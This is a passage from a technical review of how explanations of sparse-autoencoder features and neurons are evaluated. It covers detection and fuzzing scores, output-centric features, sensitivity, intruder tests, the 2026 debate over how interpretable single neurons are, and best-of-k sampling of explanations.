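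$$L(\text{behaviour})=L(\text{explanation})+L(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{explanation}) .$$

The first term is the complexity of the explanation. The second is the information needed to correct its errors, which measures how unfaithful it is.

This formula does penalise length, but much less than it may seem to. Suppose that 1,000 passages in a corpus of a million activate the feature, and that the earlier 3-word explanation misses 100 of them, all of which the 20-word explanation catches. Specifying which 100 were missed takes about 1,470 bits. If each word is a choice among 4,096 equally likely words, it takes 12 bits, so the 17 extra words take 204 bits. The longer explanation therefore gives a much shorter description overall, and would still give a shorter one if its extra words corrected only 16 of the 100 passages. The number of bits needed to specify the errors grows with the corpus,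 while the number needed for the words stays fixed, so on a large corpus this principle favours any detail that is correct and applies reasonably often.

Gauderis and colleagues recommend setting a minimum level of faithfulness and choosing the least complex explanation that meets it, rather than simply minimising the sum. With a perfect scorer, a minimum balanced accuracy of 0.95 would select the 3-word explanation, and a minimum of 0.99 would select the 20-word one. This avoids having to choose a penalty for each word, but it still needs a scorer that can apply the longer explanation. If the scorer gives a fully correct explanation only 0.90, that explanation will fail a minimum of 0.95.

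They also point out that complexity depends on the interpreter's goals, prior knowledge and abilities. "Dative case" is shorter than a description of the same pattern in everyday words, but it is simpler only for someone who knows the term, and a word count doesn't measure that difference.

Most uses of description length in this field concern something other than the wording of explanations. *Interpretability as Compression* applies it to how an SAE represents activations, before anyone has labelled a latent. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a method that searches for the shortest description of the parameters that matter for each input a network processes. The paper warns that this is only a proxy for a short description of the computation itself, and gives no reason to think its measures are the best. An SAE could do well by either standard and still have latents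 that are hard to describe in words.

### Length as a measure of complexity

An explanation's length would show how complex the feature is if every explanation were as short as accuracy allowed. The length of existing explanations is a poor guide to complexity because it depends heavily on the method. In the comparison by Boggust and colleagues, the same features had explanations with a median length of 41, 55 or 139 characters. In Zhang and Wang's data, the mean length for the same features ranged from 23 to 35 words under three different limits, while explanations of low-scoring and high-scoring features differed by less than two words.

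Boggust and colleagues avoid part of this problem by measuring a feature's complexity from the structure of its formal explanation. A feature that needs only an exact string counts as simpler than one that needs a category within a particular context. They use this measure to compare features across a model's layers. The explainer's wordiness doesn't affect the measure, but the explainer still has to find the right pattern. If it describes a complicated feature by its most obvious word, the feature will count as simple, and a detection test on random passages may well give that explanation a high score.

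## Feature behaviour that the scores do not test

Adding a true fact about a feature to its explanation can fail to raise the detection or fuzzing score. This often happens when the fact concerns the feature's effect on the model's output, which neither test measures. It can also happen when the fact concerns weak activations or text that almost fits the feature's pattern. Detection and fuzzing are supposed to cover these cases because they measure when a feature fires, but the choice of test passages often hides them.

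### Features better explained by their effect on the output

For feature 11 in the 2026 experiment, the expert's explanation said that the feature "anticipates the next token being related to applications" and scored 55% on detection. Delphi's explanation described the text that activates the feature and scored 85.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne say that automated methods produce wrong explanations for all output-centric features. "Wrong" seems too strong here, because an explanation that scores 85.5% on detection describes a real pattern in the input, even if it misses the feature's role in the output. The expert's explanation, as they quote it, says nothing direct about the input. Its low score may come from that omission, and an explanation covering both the activating text and the predicted token might have scored close to Delphi's.

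The expert's wording does imply that the feature should fire where a word about applications is likely to come next. But to use this, the scorer has to guess what another model would predict at each point in a passage. EleutherAI met this problem in 2024 with a feature of Pythia, a small language model, that fired on function words and punctuation. The tokens before them had nothing in common. The explainer produced a sensible explanation only after it was given the tokens the feature promotes, such as "her", "she" and "herself". EleutherAI gave the true explanation as "this feature promotes gendered pronouns" and concluded that scoring it faithfully requires a causal test.

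Paulo and colleagues describe a similar feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. Its detection score was 0.6. They expect such features to get harder to explain from their inputs as models become more capable, because the explainer has to approximate more of the model's computation. Their effect on the output may stay simple.

Parkhamchuk and Payne's estimate that about 15% of features are output-centric is uncertain. Their audit found 7 output-centric features among 50, which would give a 95% interval of about 7% to 26% if the 50 were a random sample. The share probably also depends on the layer. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models and found the 20 tokens that each feature's direction most favours in the output. A feature's input score is the share of its top activating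 tokens that are among those 20. Its output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of the highest-ranked of the 20 after a neutral prompt.

Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers and near zero in the last third, where output scores rose. Parkhamchuk and Payne's 15% comes from layer 20 of 26, which is in that last third, so it may be too high for the model as a whole. A feature with a low input score can still have an input pattern, because the low score means only that the feature fires on different tokens from the ones it promotes.

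The distinction matters to anyone who uses explanations to choose features for steering. One feature fires on the word "primary", but amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Another has an input score of 0 but steers the model into coherent sentences about hair. By dropping features with low output scores, Arad and colleagues raised the average score on AxBench, a steering benchmark, from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 at a later layer. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on SAE research, found a similar distinction. Many of the features that agents chose for Portuguese had activations that separated the target text well, but few reliably steered the model. The features that four of the agents chose had no effect on any of six prompts.

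### Explanations written from the output

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* offers two cheap ways to explain a feature by its effects. VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction $\mathbf{v}_f$ by the matrix $W_U$ that the model uses to turn internal vectors into token scores:

$$\mathbf{w}=W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v}_f).$$

The largest entries of $\mathbf{w}$ show which tokens the feature promotes. TokenChange amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. In both methods, GPT-4o mini then writes an explanation from the list of tokens.

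The paper scores explanations with two tests. For the input test, a language model reads the explanation and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The explanation passes if the feature's mean activation is higher on the first five. For the output test, the researchers generate text while amplifying the feature, then do the same with two random features. A judge model reads the explanation and picks the set of texts that the explanation fits, so a random guess has a one in three chance of being right. The researchers match steering strength by KL divergence from the unsteered output.

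Explanations based on activating text usually did better on the input test, and explanations based on promoted tokens did better on the output test, by margins of up to 15 to 30 points. Explanations that used all the evidence did best on both tests in most settings. For Gemma-2, they beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points. So an explanation can describe a feature's output without scoring worse on the input test. But both tests are fairly lenient, and the paper calls its output test noisy.

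The researchers also compared the two kinds of explanation by hand for 100 features, using only explanations that had passed both tests. The explanations were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they described different aspects of the feature and were more complete together, as with a feature that fires on political events and promotes units of time. For another 23%, the output explanation was a more general version of the input one, and for 13% the two had no clear relation.

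*From Input to Output* found even less overlap among 215 features with reliable explanations of both input and output. Input and output had the same meaning in 29% of these features. In 64%, the meanings differed but were related. For example, one feature fires on "tourism" and promotes place names such as Malibu and Kauai. The remaining 7% had no established connection between the two. One of these fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". These figures are compatible with the 15% estimate, because Parkhamchuk and Payne counted only features that the output explains better. An explanation limited to activating text seems to miss part of what well over half of features do, but it can still be accurate about when they fire.

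Paulo and colleagues score effects on the output in another way. Let $z$ be the explanation, $i$ a text generated while steering the feature, and $g$ a text generated without steering. The intervention score is

$$S=\mathbb{E}[\log p(z\mid i)]-\mathbb{E}[\log p(z\mid g)],$$

where $p$ is the probability that the scorer assigns to the explanation after reading the text. They compare features only at a fixed steering strength, because strong enough steering makes any feature's effect obvious. Across the features of one SAE, this score had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing. The two scores belonged to different explanations, one written from activating text and the other from the effects of steering. The result therefore suggests that some features with poor fuzzing scores have clear effects on the output. It doesn't show that improving an explanation on one test makes it worse on the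 other.

### A 2023 audit of OpenAI's best explanations

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested whether a high simulation score guarantees an accurate explanation. The researchers randomly selected 300 of about 1,700 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8 (OpenAI counted just over 1,000). They used GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and put each one in a sentence. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated each neuron and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether it fitted the explanation.

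Mean precision was 0.64, so neurons failed to fire on about a third of the text that matched their explanations. Mean recall was 0.50, so half of the text that made them fire did not match the explanations. The mean F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56, compared with 0.00 for explanations paired with random neurons. One neuron, explained as "days of the week", fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. As in the "stop" example, random test passages would rarely expose such errors.

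The F1 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation scores, but every explanation in the sample had a simulation score between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little variation to correlate. The audit also counted any activation above zero as firing, so missing a weak activation lowered recall as much as missing a strong one, whereas the simulation score depends mainly on strong activations.

For the causal test, the researchers swapped activations between prompts. If some neurons carry the year in "The year after 2023 is", giving them the values they take in "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer "2001". They chose neurons whose explanations mentioned concepts such as numbers, verbs or locations, and swapped their activations on tasks that depended on those concepts. On most tasks, these neurons had no more effect than randomly chosen ones. Only the explanations about numbers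 did better than chance.

Neurons chosen because their activations correlated with the relevant words had much larger effects, so there were causally important neurons that the explanations failed to identify. However, the researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron altered the model's behaviour, and even the well-chosen sets contained hundreds of neurons. An explanation could be right about when a neuron fires and still fail this test because the neuron does little by itself.

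### Weak activations

Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts tried to account for weak activations as well as strong ones. Whether a test rewards this depends partly on which passages it uses. Paulo and colleagues compared explanations written from a feature's strongest examples with ones written from examples across the whole range of activations. Explanations from the strongest examples were more specific and better at ruling out non-activating text, but their accuracy fell steeply on the weakest activations, and on average they scored lower on both detection and fuzzing. Examples from the whole range sometimes led to explanations too broad to be meaningful.

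An explainer can score higher on detection by covering weak activations when the test passages come from the whole activation range, as they do in Paulo and colleagues' work. If an explanation helped the scorer recognise another 30% of the activating passages without adding false positives, balanced accuracy would rise by 15 points.

The trouble is that weak activations may have no pattern that a scorer could use. EleutherAI found that they tend to be less related to the concept the feature represents, especially in smaller SAEs, and are harder to score. Suppose an expert adds, correctly, that a feature also fires weakly on some kinds of list. If the new clause covers another 10% of the activating passages but also fits 20% of the others, balanced accuracy changes by

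$$\frac12(0.10-0.20)=-0.05 .$$

The added clause is true, but it lowers the score even with a perfect scorer. This isn't clearly a fault in the test, because the longer explanation is a worse guide to when the feature fires. The longer explanation could still be useful to a researcher who needs to know everything that can make the feature fire.

### Sensitivity and near misses

A near miss can occur because the explanation is too broad or because the feature fails to fire on text that fits its own pattern. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* isolates the second problem by leaving explanations out. GPT-4.1-mini reads 15 snippets that activate a feature and writes ten new texts like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts on which it fires.

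Most features had high sensitivity. In a group of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. Of 1,347 features with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. The 82 are 6% of these interpretable features, although Parkhamchuk and Payne cite the paper as finding poor sensitivity in the majority. Each feature was tested on ten texts, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. A feature that fires on 80% of such texts would fire on five or fewer out of ten about 3% of the time, but chance explains practically none of the 23 with 0.2 or less.

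The new texts seem to belong to the features' patterns. In a blind check, human raters judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. The main limitation is that the method requires features that fire often and still fire on short snippets, which excluded 79% of the features in the million-latent SAEs.

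The sensitivity test doesn't use explanations, so better ones can't raise a feature's sensitivity. But it does measure how well a model can write activating text from examples, and the researchers treat working from examples as a stand-in for having a perfect explanation. In early trials, adding an automated explanation to the examples made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. The researchers attributed this to the explanations being too general.

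Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, do test the explanation, with four measures:

- **Clarity.** A model writes passages from the explanation, and the score shows how well the feature's activation separates them from random natural text. It equals $|2\,\mathrm{AUROC}-1|$.
- **Responsiveness.** A model rates natural passages, drawn from high and lower activation levels, for whether they contain the concept. The same formula then compares activations on passages with and without it.
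- **Purity.** This is the average precision on the same rated passages. It falls when other kinds of text also activate the feature strongly.
- **Faithfulness.** The researchers steer the feature at several strengths, and a model judges what share of the generated texts contains the concept. If $R_0$ is the share with the feature set to zero and $R_{\max}$ the highest share at any strength, the score is $\max(R_{\max}-R_0,0)/(1-R_0)$.

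One feature fires on the expression "under someone's belt", and its explanation is "belt". Responsiveness and purity are high because natural passages that activate the feature contain the word, but clarity is low because a model asked to write about belts is unlikely to produce the idiom.

Puri and colleagues tested explanations of 1,000 features from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the same layer that Parkhamchuk and Payne used. The table compares three kinds of explanation.

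| Explanation | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| From activating text, with a tuned prompt | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| From promoted tokens | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

The tuned prompt improved every measure except faithfulness. Only the explanations written from promoted tokens improved faithfulness, and they did worse than the tuned prompt on the other three measures. The gain of 0.08 should be read with some caution, because the faithfulness of the first two kinds of explanation is 0.17 in another of the paper's comparisons. Puri and colleagues don't check whether steered text is still coherent, and their faithfulness measure can't detect a feature that suppresses a concept.

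FADE also updates the 2023 audit. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Puri and colleagues evaluated the 10% of Choi and colleagues' explanations with the highest simulation scores. These were only marginally better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity, so high simulation scores still don't guarantee a precise explanation. Single neurons also still seem to have little effect on the output, with an average faithfulness of about 0.01 in Gemma-2-2B. SAE latents averaged 0.17, which is better but not high.

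### Is there room above the plateau?

The scores probably miss some feature behaviour, and the evidence is strongest for explanations that are nearly right. Puri and colleagues found a cluster of SAE features with low clarity but moderate to high responsiveness and purity. Their explanations come close to the right concept but aren't precise enough to produce activating text. For example, correcting "belt" to "under someone's belt" should raise clarity considerably but barely change a detection score based on random passages.

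The features don't seem to limit clarity, at least not the common ones. Texts that a model wrote from examples activated features in the 65,000-latent SAEs more than 90% of the time. When EleutherAI had a model write from 300 explanations instead, a significant fraction of the explanations produced no activating sentences. *SAEExplainer* includes a similar failure, in which text based on the explanation "third-person singular verbs" didn't activate a feature that fires on "Hates" in film titles. The studies used different SAEs and writers, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

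*From Input to Output* shows that explainers can still differ on a test that includes near misses. Its input score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on passages that should activate the feature and on near misses that should not. The paper's agent scored 91.4% on 100 features, against 78.3% for *SAGE*. But the agent used this same score to revise its explanations, and it scored 82.1% before those revisions. Most of its lead therefore came from feedback on the test, which Parkhamchuk and Payne blame for their agent's narrow focus on detection and fuzzing. Here, however, a higher score requires an explanation that more exactly separates passages that activate the feature from near misses.

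Adding a correct clause about a feature's effects on the output can improve an explanation without changing its detection score, if the scorer ignores that clause. The results for combined explanations suggest that this is achievable.

Detection and fuzzing can be defended on the grounds that they were never meant to measure a feature's causal role. Paulo and colleagues call them "correlational", propose intervention scoring as a separate test, and advise using more than one score. This is a good defence of the tests, but a weaker one of how researchers use them. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), lists 11 studies that correlate simulated activations with real ones and only three that score explanations by steering. An agent rewarded only for detection and fuzzing scores gets no reward for investigating outputs, and Parkhamchuk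 and Payne's agent did neglect its steering tool.

The reply also doesn't cover near misses. An input-based score ought to test whether a feature fires on every "belt" or only when the word is in an idiom, since that is a fact about the feature's inputs.

Researchers could check directly for room for improvement by running the 27 existing sets of explanations through FADE's clarity test and the three-way output test. If the experts' explanations are better in the ways Parkhamchuk and Payne believe, they should score at least as well as Delphi's on these tests. If they score lower here too, the case that detection and fuzzing undervalued them becomes much weaker.

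## Whether the features have a short true explanation

Changing an explanation from "belt" to "under someone's belt" improves it because a few words are enough to state that feature's pattern. Other features may have no pattern that a sentence can capture, and no explainer could do well on those. Researchers usually attribute the lack of such a pattern to polysemanticity, feature splitting or feature absorption. Of the three, only polysemanticity should lower scores much on the usual tests.

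### How each defect limits a single sentence

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) describes a polysemantic neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If the four contexts are equally common, an explanation that names only one of them has a balanced accuracy of at most $\frac12(1+\frac14)=0.625$.

A vaguer sentence may score higher. Suppose "text with a conventional format" fits all four contexts but also fits a share $f$ of the non-activating passages. Its balanced accuracy is $1-f/2$, which is above 0.625 when $f$ is below 0.75. *NeuronScope* (2026), which presents a system of agents for explaining polysemantic neurons, makes a similar criticism of earlier methods, arguing that insisting on one description per neuron produces vague generalisations.

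Polysemanticity limits the maximum score of a one-sentence explanation only when the feature has more contexts than the sentence can list. The nine-word explanation "Academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests or Korean text" would score 1.00 with an ideal scorer if those were the neuron's only contexts.

Feature splitting might produce two features that each fire on about half of all month names, with no describable difference between the halves. The best short explanation of either feature is "month names", which is too broad. Its score is again $1-f/2$, where $f$ is now the share of non-activating passages that mention a month belonging to the other feature. If the non-activating passages are random and one in 50 mentions such a month, the ceiling is 0.99. If half of them come from the other feature, the ceiling is 0.75.

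With absorption, a feature might fire on the names of US cities but not on "Chicago", because a separate Chicago feature fires there instead. The SAE's training objective encourages this. Suppose the model represents "Chicago" as the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1, one for US cities and one for Chicago. Using a separate latent for each vector would take a coefficient of 1 each, or 2 in total. A single Chicago latent pointing along the sum rebuilds it equally well with a coefficient of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, so the sparsity penalty is smaller if the city latent stays at zero.

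Suppose a feature activates on the names of US cities except Chicago. The explanation "names of US cities" is wrong about passages that mention only Chicago, but a random test set will rarely include one. A person could also correct the explanation by adding "except Chicago". A short explanation can't cover all the exceptions only when a feature has many arbitrary ones.

If Parkhamchuk and Payne's non-activating passages were random, splitting and absorption can account for very little of the 15 points that Delphi lost on detection. Polysemanticity or features that fire without any pattern could account for more.

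### Changing the feature and keeping the method

In 2023, Bills and colleagues looked for directions (weighted combinations of neurons) that were easier to explain than single neurons. Leo Gao's search alternated between improving the explanation of a direction and adjusting the direction to fit the explanation. In one layer of GPT-2 XL, the directions it found had a mean simulation score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons.

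That closes about two thirds of the gap between the neurons' mean score and a perfect one, so the choice of unit mattered a lot. However, the search selected directions by their scores, so it would have favoured any whose explanations were too broad in ways the test didn't catch. The result also doesn't show that the model uses these directions, or that together they cover what the layer does.

One possible reason for the neurons' low scores is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so mixes them. *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition if the interpretable directions don't line up with single neurons. The post also cites a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues that found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron. If a neuron had 3.6 equally common patterns, an explanation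 naming one of them could reach a balanced accuracy of only about 0.64.

### Scoring a feature without an explanation

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, measure a feature's coherence without using an explanation, so the explainer's skill doesn't affect the result. A reader sees five passages of 32 tokens each. Four activate the feature, all from the same tenth of its activation range, and have the firing tokens highlighted. The fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one, and has random tokens highlighted. The reader has to find the intruder, and a random guess is right 20% of the time.

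Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 latents from SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. Their accuracy averaged 65% overall and 78% on the strongest activations. If they either saw the pattern or guessed at random, 65% accuracy means they saw it in about 56% of trials. Accuracy was above 80% on one third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 took the same test, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human ones. Two human readers agreed about as closely with each other, with a correlation of 0.87 on a smaller set of 40 latents. In earlier work, fuzzing and detection scores agreed less well with human ratings, although people in that comparison weren't doing the same task as the model. People mostly found the latents more interpretable than Claude did, so a model judge may underestimate how coherent a feature is. A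 version of the test that uses less compute, comparing passages with a small embedding model, had a correlation of only 0.48 with human scores.

A variant of the test includes the weak activations that Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts tried to cover. All five passages activate the feature, but one comes from a different tenth of the activation range. If a feature had one meaning and was either on or off, nobody should be able to pick out the odd passage. Llama 3.1 70B picked it out 51% of the time when four passages came from the top tenth and one from the bottom. An explanation that fits the strongest activations may therefore fit the weakest ones badly.

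A feature can be coherent in this sense without having a short explanation. Paulo and Belrose reject the assumption that a few words can express the meaning of every interpretable feature, and a reader might well recognise a style of writing without being able to name it. A feature can also lack this coherence and still have a short explanation. If a feature has four equally common and unrelated contexts, there is an 84% chance that at least one of the four genuine passages is the only one from its context, which makes it look as odd as the intruder. A reader who relies only on resemblance among the five passages would be right at most about 46% of the time, yet a nine-word list of the contexts could earn a perfect detection score.

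### Atomic interpretable units and hidden polysemanticity

Coherent features could still form a poor set. Zhang and Wang ask what the features of an SAE should be like as a whole if people are going to use them to explain a model's decisions. They start with the token "Socrates" in an argument about whether Socrates is mortal. Tracing the model's answer to that token doesn't settle whether the model used it as a person's name, the subject of a premise or a term in a logical pattern. An "atomic interpretable unit" should not leave this kind of ambiguity. They derive five criteria:

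- **Non-redundancy.** No two features represent the same concept.
- **Completeness.** Every concept has a feature.
- **Monosemanticity.** No feature represents more than one concept.
- **No dead units.** Every feature gets some use.
- **Per-input sparsity.** Only a few features are active on any one input.

An SAE with fewer features than there are concepts has to leave some concepts out or combine several in one feature. An SAE with more features than concepts will have dead or duplicate features. Polysemanticity can therefore result from a dictionary that is too small, and splitting from one that is too large.

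Ordinary tests can miss polysemanticity. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that fires only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, about 0.01% of tokens. If tokens were independent, a test on 1,000 random tokens would have a 90% chance of containing neither. Testing on the strongest activations wouldn't necessarily help, because if those all concerned Socrates, the explanation "mentions of Socrates" could score close to 1 while missing Los Angeles.

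A second problem is how to average over features. Zhang and Wang define the dominance of feature $i$ on input $x$ as its share of the total activation,

$$\rho_i(x)=\frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|},$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$ on $x$. They evaluated hundreds of SAEs, with between 4,000 and 128,000 features each. In the median SAE, the ten features that fire most often supply 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some SAEs they supply over 30%. The features with the highest mean dominance are systematically harder to explain than the rest, and also more redundant, meaning that their directions nearly duplicate those of other features. An SAE can look monosemantic on average because an equal-weighted average hardly registers them.

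The effect on the average is modest in a typical SAE. If the ten most active features score 0.60 and the other 16,000 average 0.85, the plain mean is 0.85. Weighting each feature by its share of activation lowers it to 0.83 when the ten supply 7.8% of the activation, and to 0.775 when they supply 30%.

Making an SAE sparser may not help. For GPT-2 Small, sparser SAEs had higher dominance in 17 of 18 combinations of size and architecture. Zhang and Wang leave open whether stronger sparsity separates concepts or mostly concentrates activation in fewer features.

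They also acknowledge that their evidence on monosemanticity depends on the explainer, the evaluator and how finely one divides concepts. So "less interpretable" here means that a model's explanations predicted the feature less well. The explainer may have missed the pattern. The word limit was probably not the main problem, since loosening it helped only a little.

### The 2026 dispute over neurons

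Cammarata argued in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons don't need untangling. Cammarata started OpenAI's 2023 project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. The essay's preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". The audit found that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. If a neuron's two poles are independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole.

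Some of the essay's examples are neurons that looked polysemantic until someone found a better description. A well-known neuron in an image model fires on cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes an example of a neuron that fired on "pr", on encoded web addresses and on Bengali text. The addresses, when decoded, turned out to contain "pr" words.

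Other neurons seem to have spread from one pattern to related ones. One detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization. An explanation that covers only the main pattern would miss the related ones, but it could still score 0.95 if they made up just a tenth of the activating test passages.

The most relevant comparison uses neurons from GPT-2 XL, the model studied in the 2023 work. Cammarata had interpreted 1.7% of them then, and now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The neurons are the same and sampling error is only about 4 points either way, so the increase must come from better tools or a looser standard.

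The standard probably changed. Mowshowitz warns that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. The GPT-2 figure removes the difference in models, but "one main meaning" is still a different test from the 2023 one. Cammarata says the share depends on how far down the activation range one looks and on what counts as one thing. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, as IBTimes UK reports in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

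*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, tested descriptions directly on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which activates only some of its neurons on each token. Agents ran experiments and wrote descriptions, which a judge model used to predict whether a neuron would fire. Its predictions were 95% accurate, but the comparison was with random text, so a description as broad as "the word 'stop'" could also have done well. A harder test replaced strong activations with ones simulated from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off.

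Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons had either a single function or one that mattered far more than the others, though they say some are genuinely polysemantic. Neurons also exerted most of their influence when they activated strongly. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the part of the model the researchers studied raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. If SAE latents behave the same way, much of what Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts wrote about weak activations may have been true but of little relevance to the model's predictions.

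Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons output and finds that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the token "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The two inputs have little in common, but "promotes 'John'" describes the neuron's effect in both. The neuron's automated description, generated with Choi and colleagues' method, doesn't mention John. The 1% is a share of cases rather than neurons, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have a one-sentence explanation.

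Even a sentence for every neuron would not make a model easy to explain. The LessWrong account inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, reports how many neurons 23 models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. At ten words per neuron, describing the neurons the largest model needs for one token would take nearly three million words. SAEs may not avoid this problem, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

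Together, the results suggest that a sentence can describe the main function of most neurons in recent models, at least when they fire strongly. They provide less evidence about the weaker activations that detection tests often include. The 90% figure still needs an independent check, and inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test it.

### Messy feature or poor explanation?

An ideal scorer gives 0.75 to an explanation that has room for only two of a feature's four equally common contexts. It gives the same score, with the same precision and recall, to an explanation of the "stop" feature that mentions only "don't". The first feature has no better explanation within the length limit, but the second feature's explanation needs only two more words.

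Cammarata's essay lists five reasons why a neuron may seem polysemantic: bad tools, bad explanations, poor learning by the network, recursive generalization and superposition. The first two are faults in the investigation, and the other three concern the network itself. Any of the five could lower an explanation's score, and so could a scorer that misapplies a good explanation.

The intruder test can rule out some of these causes. If readers easily spot the intruder but the explanation scores badly, the feature has a visible pattern, and the explanation or the scorer is probably at fault. Poor results on both tests are harder to interpret. The "pr" neuron has a very short explanation, but it would probably do badly on an intruder test because a reader who can't decode the web addresses or read Bengali would see unrelated passages.

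The low scores on diffuse features in the 2026 experiment do not show whether those features have short true explanations. One good explanation would be enough to show that a feature has one, and such an explanation could still exist after any number of failed attempts to find it.

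## Whether more search and better tools still raise scores

Failed attempts can't prove that a feature has no good short explanation, but they are stronger evidence if extra effort no longer raises scores. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent used much more effort than Delphi and only matched its scores. In most other studies, more search raised scores, but the gains vary widely from test to test, and some come from picking whichever explanation happened to score best.

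### Sampling many explanations

The simplest kind of search is best-of-$k$ sampling, which generates $k$ explanations, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. Choi and colleagues did this for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with GPT-4o-mini as the explainer. To make the samples more diverse, they varied which activating passages and worked example went into each prompt, using between 10 and 20 passages and one example from a pool of 19. The simulator scored the explanations on 25 other passages, 20 with very high activations and five chosen at random.

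Extra samples help because an explainer can easily miss a pattern. For the neuron whose five explanations scored between 0.01 and 0.86, the lower-scoring explanations mentioned technical terms, capital letters and stability, while the highest-scoring one listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". If an explainer has a one in five chance of noticing a pattern like this on each attempt, it has a 67% chance of finding it within five attempts and a more than 99% chance within 25.

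The average winning score follows the curve introduced earlier, $S_k=S_\infty-a\,k^{-b}$. Choi and colleagues fitted it to results for up to 25 samples, averaged over 2,000 neurons, and it correctly predicted the averages for up to 50. A curve of this shape can look flat well before it reaches its asymptote. If $b$ were 0.5, doubling the number of samples would close only 29% of the remaining distance, so a gain of 0.01 from doubling would still leave the score 0.024 below $S_\infty$.

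### Training an explainer on its best samples

Fine-tuning the explainer can also raise the asymptote. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on its own winning explanations, each the best of 50. With 50 samples, the fine-tuned explainer scored as well as the original would have with 150, and its fitted asymptote was higher. They then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on winning explanations from the fine-tuned one. The asymptote rose again, but the improvement was much smaller.

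So a plateau in one explainer's scores may not be the highest possible score. In principle, a language model that samples its words at random can write any sentence, so with unlimited samples both explainers would find the best explanation and their curves would meet at the highest possible score. The fitted asymptotes differ because they extrapolate from a few dozen samples, so they are better read as estimates of the score each explainer can reach with a realistic number of samples.

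Part of the rise in these curves is luck, because Choi and colleagues calculated them from the same passages they used to choose the winners. For 100 neurons, they also scored the winners of 25 samples on fresh passages. These scores differed from the original ones by 0.04 on average and were often slightly lower. Luck doesn't explain the benefit of training, though, because choosing from the original explainer's 150 samples leaves more room for luck than choosing from the fine-tuned explainer's 50. On fresh passages, the fine-tuned explainer would probably score slightly higher than the original instead of matching it.

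The doubt raised earlier about the fine-tuned simulator is more serious. If the simulator is biased towards the explainer's style, the higher asymptote partly reflects a better match between the two models.

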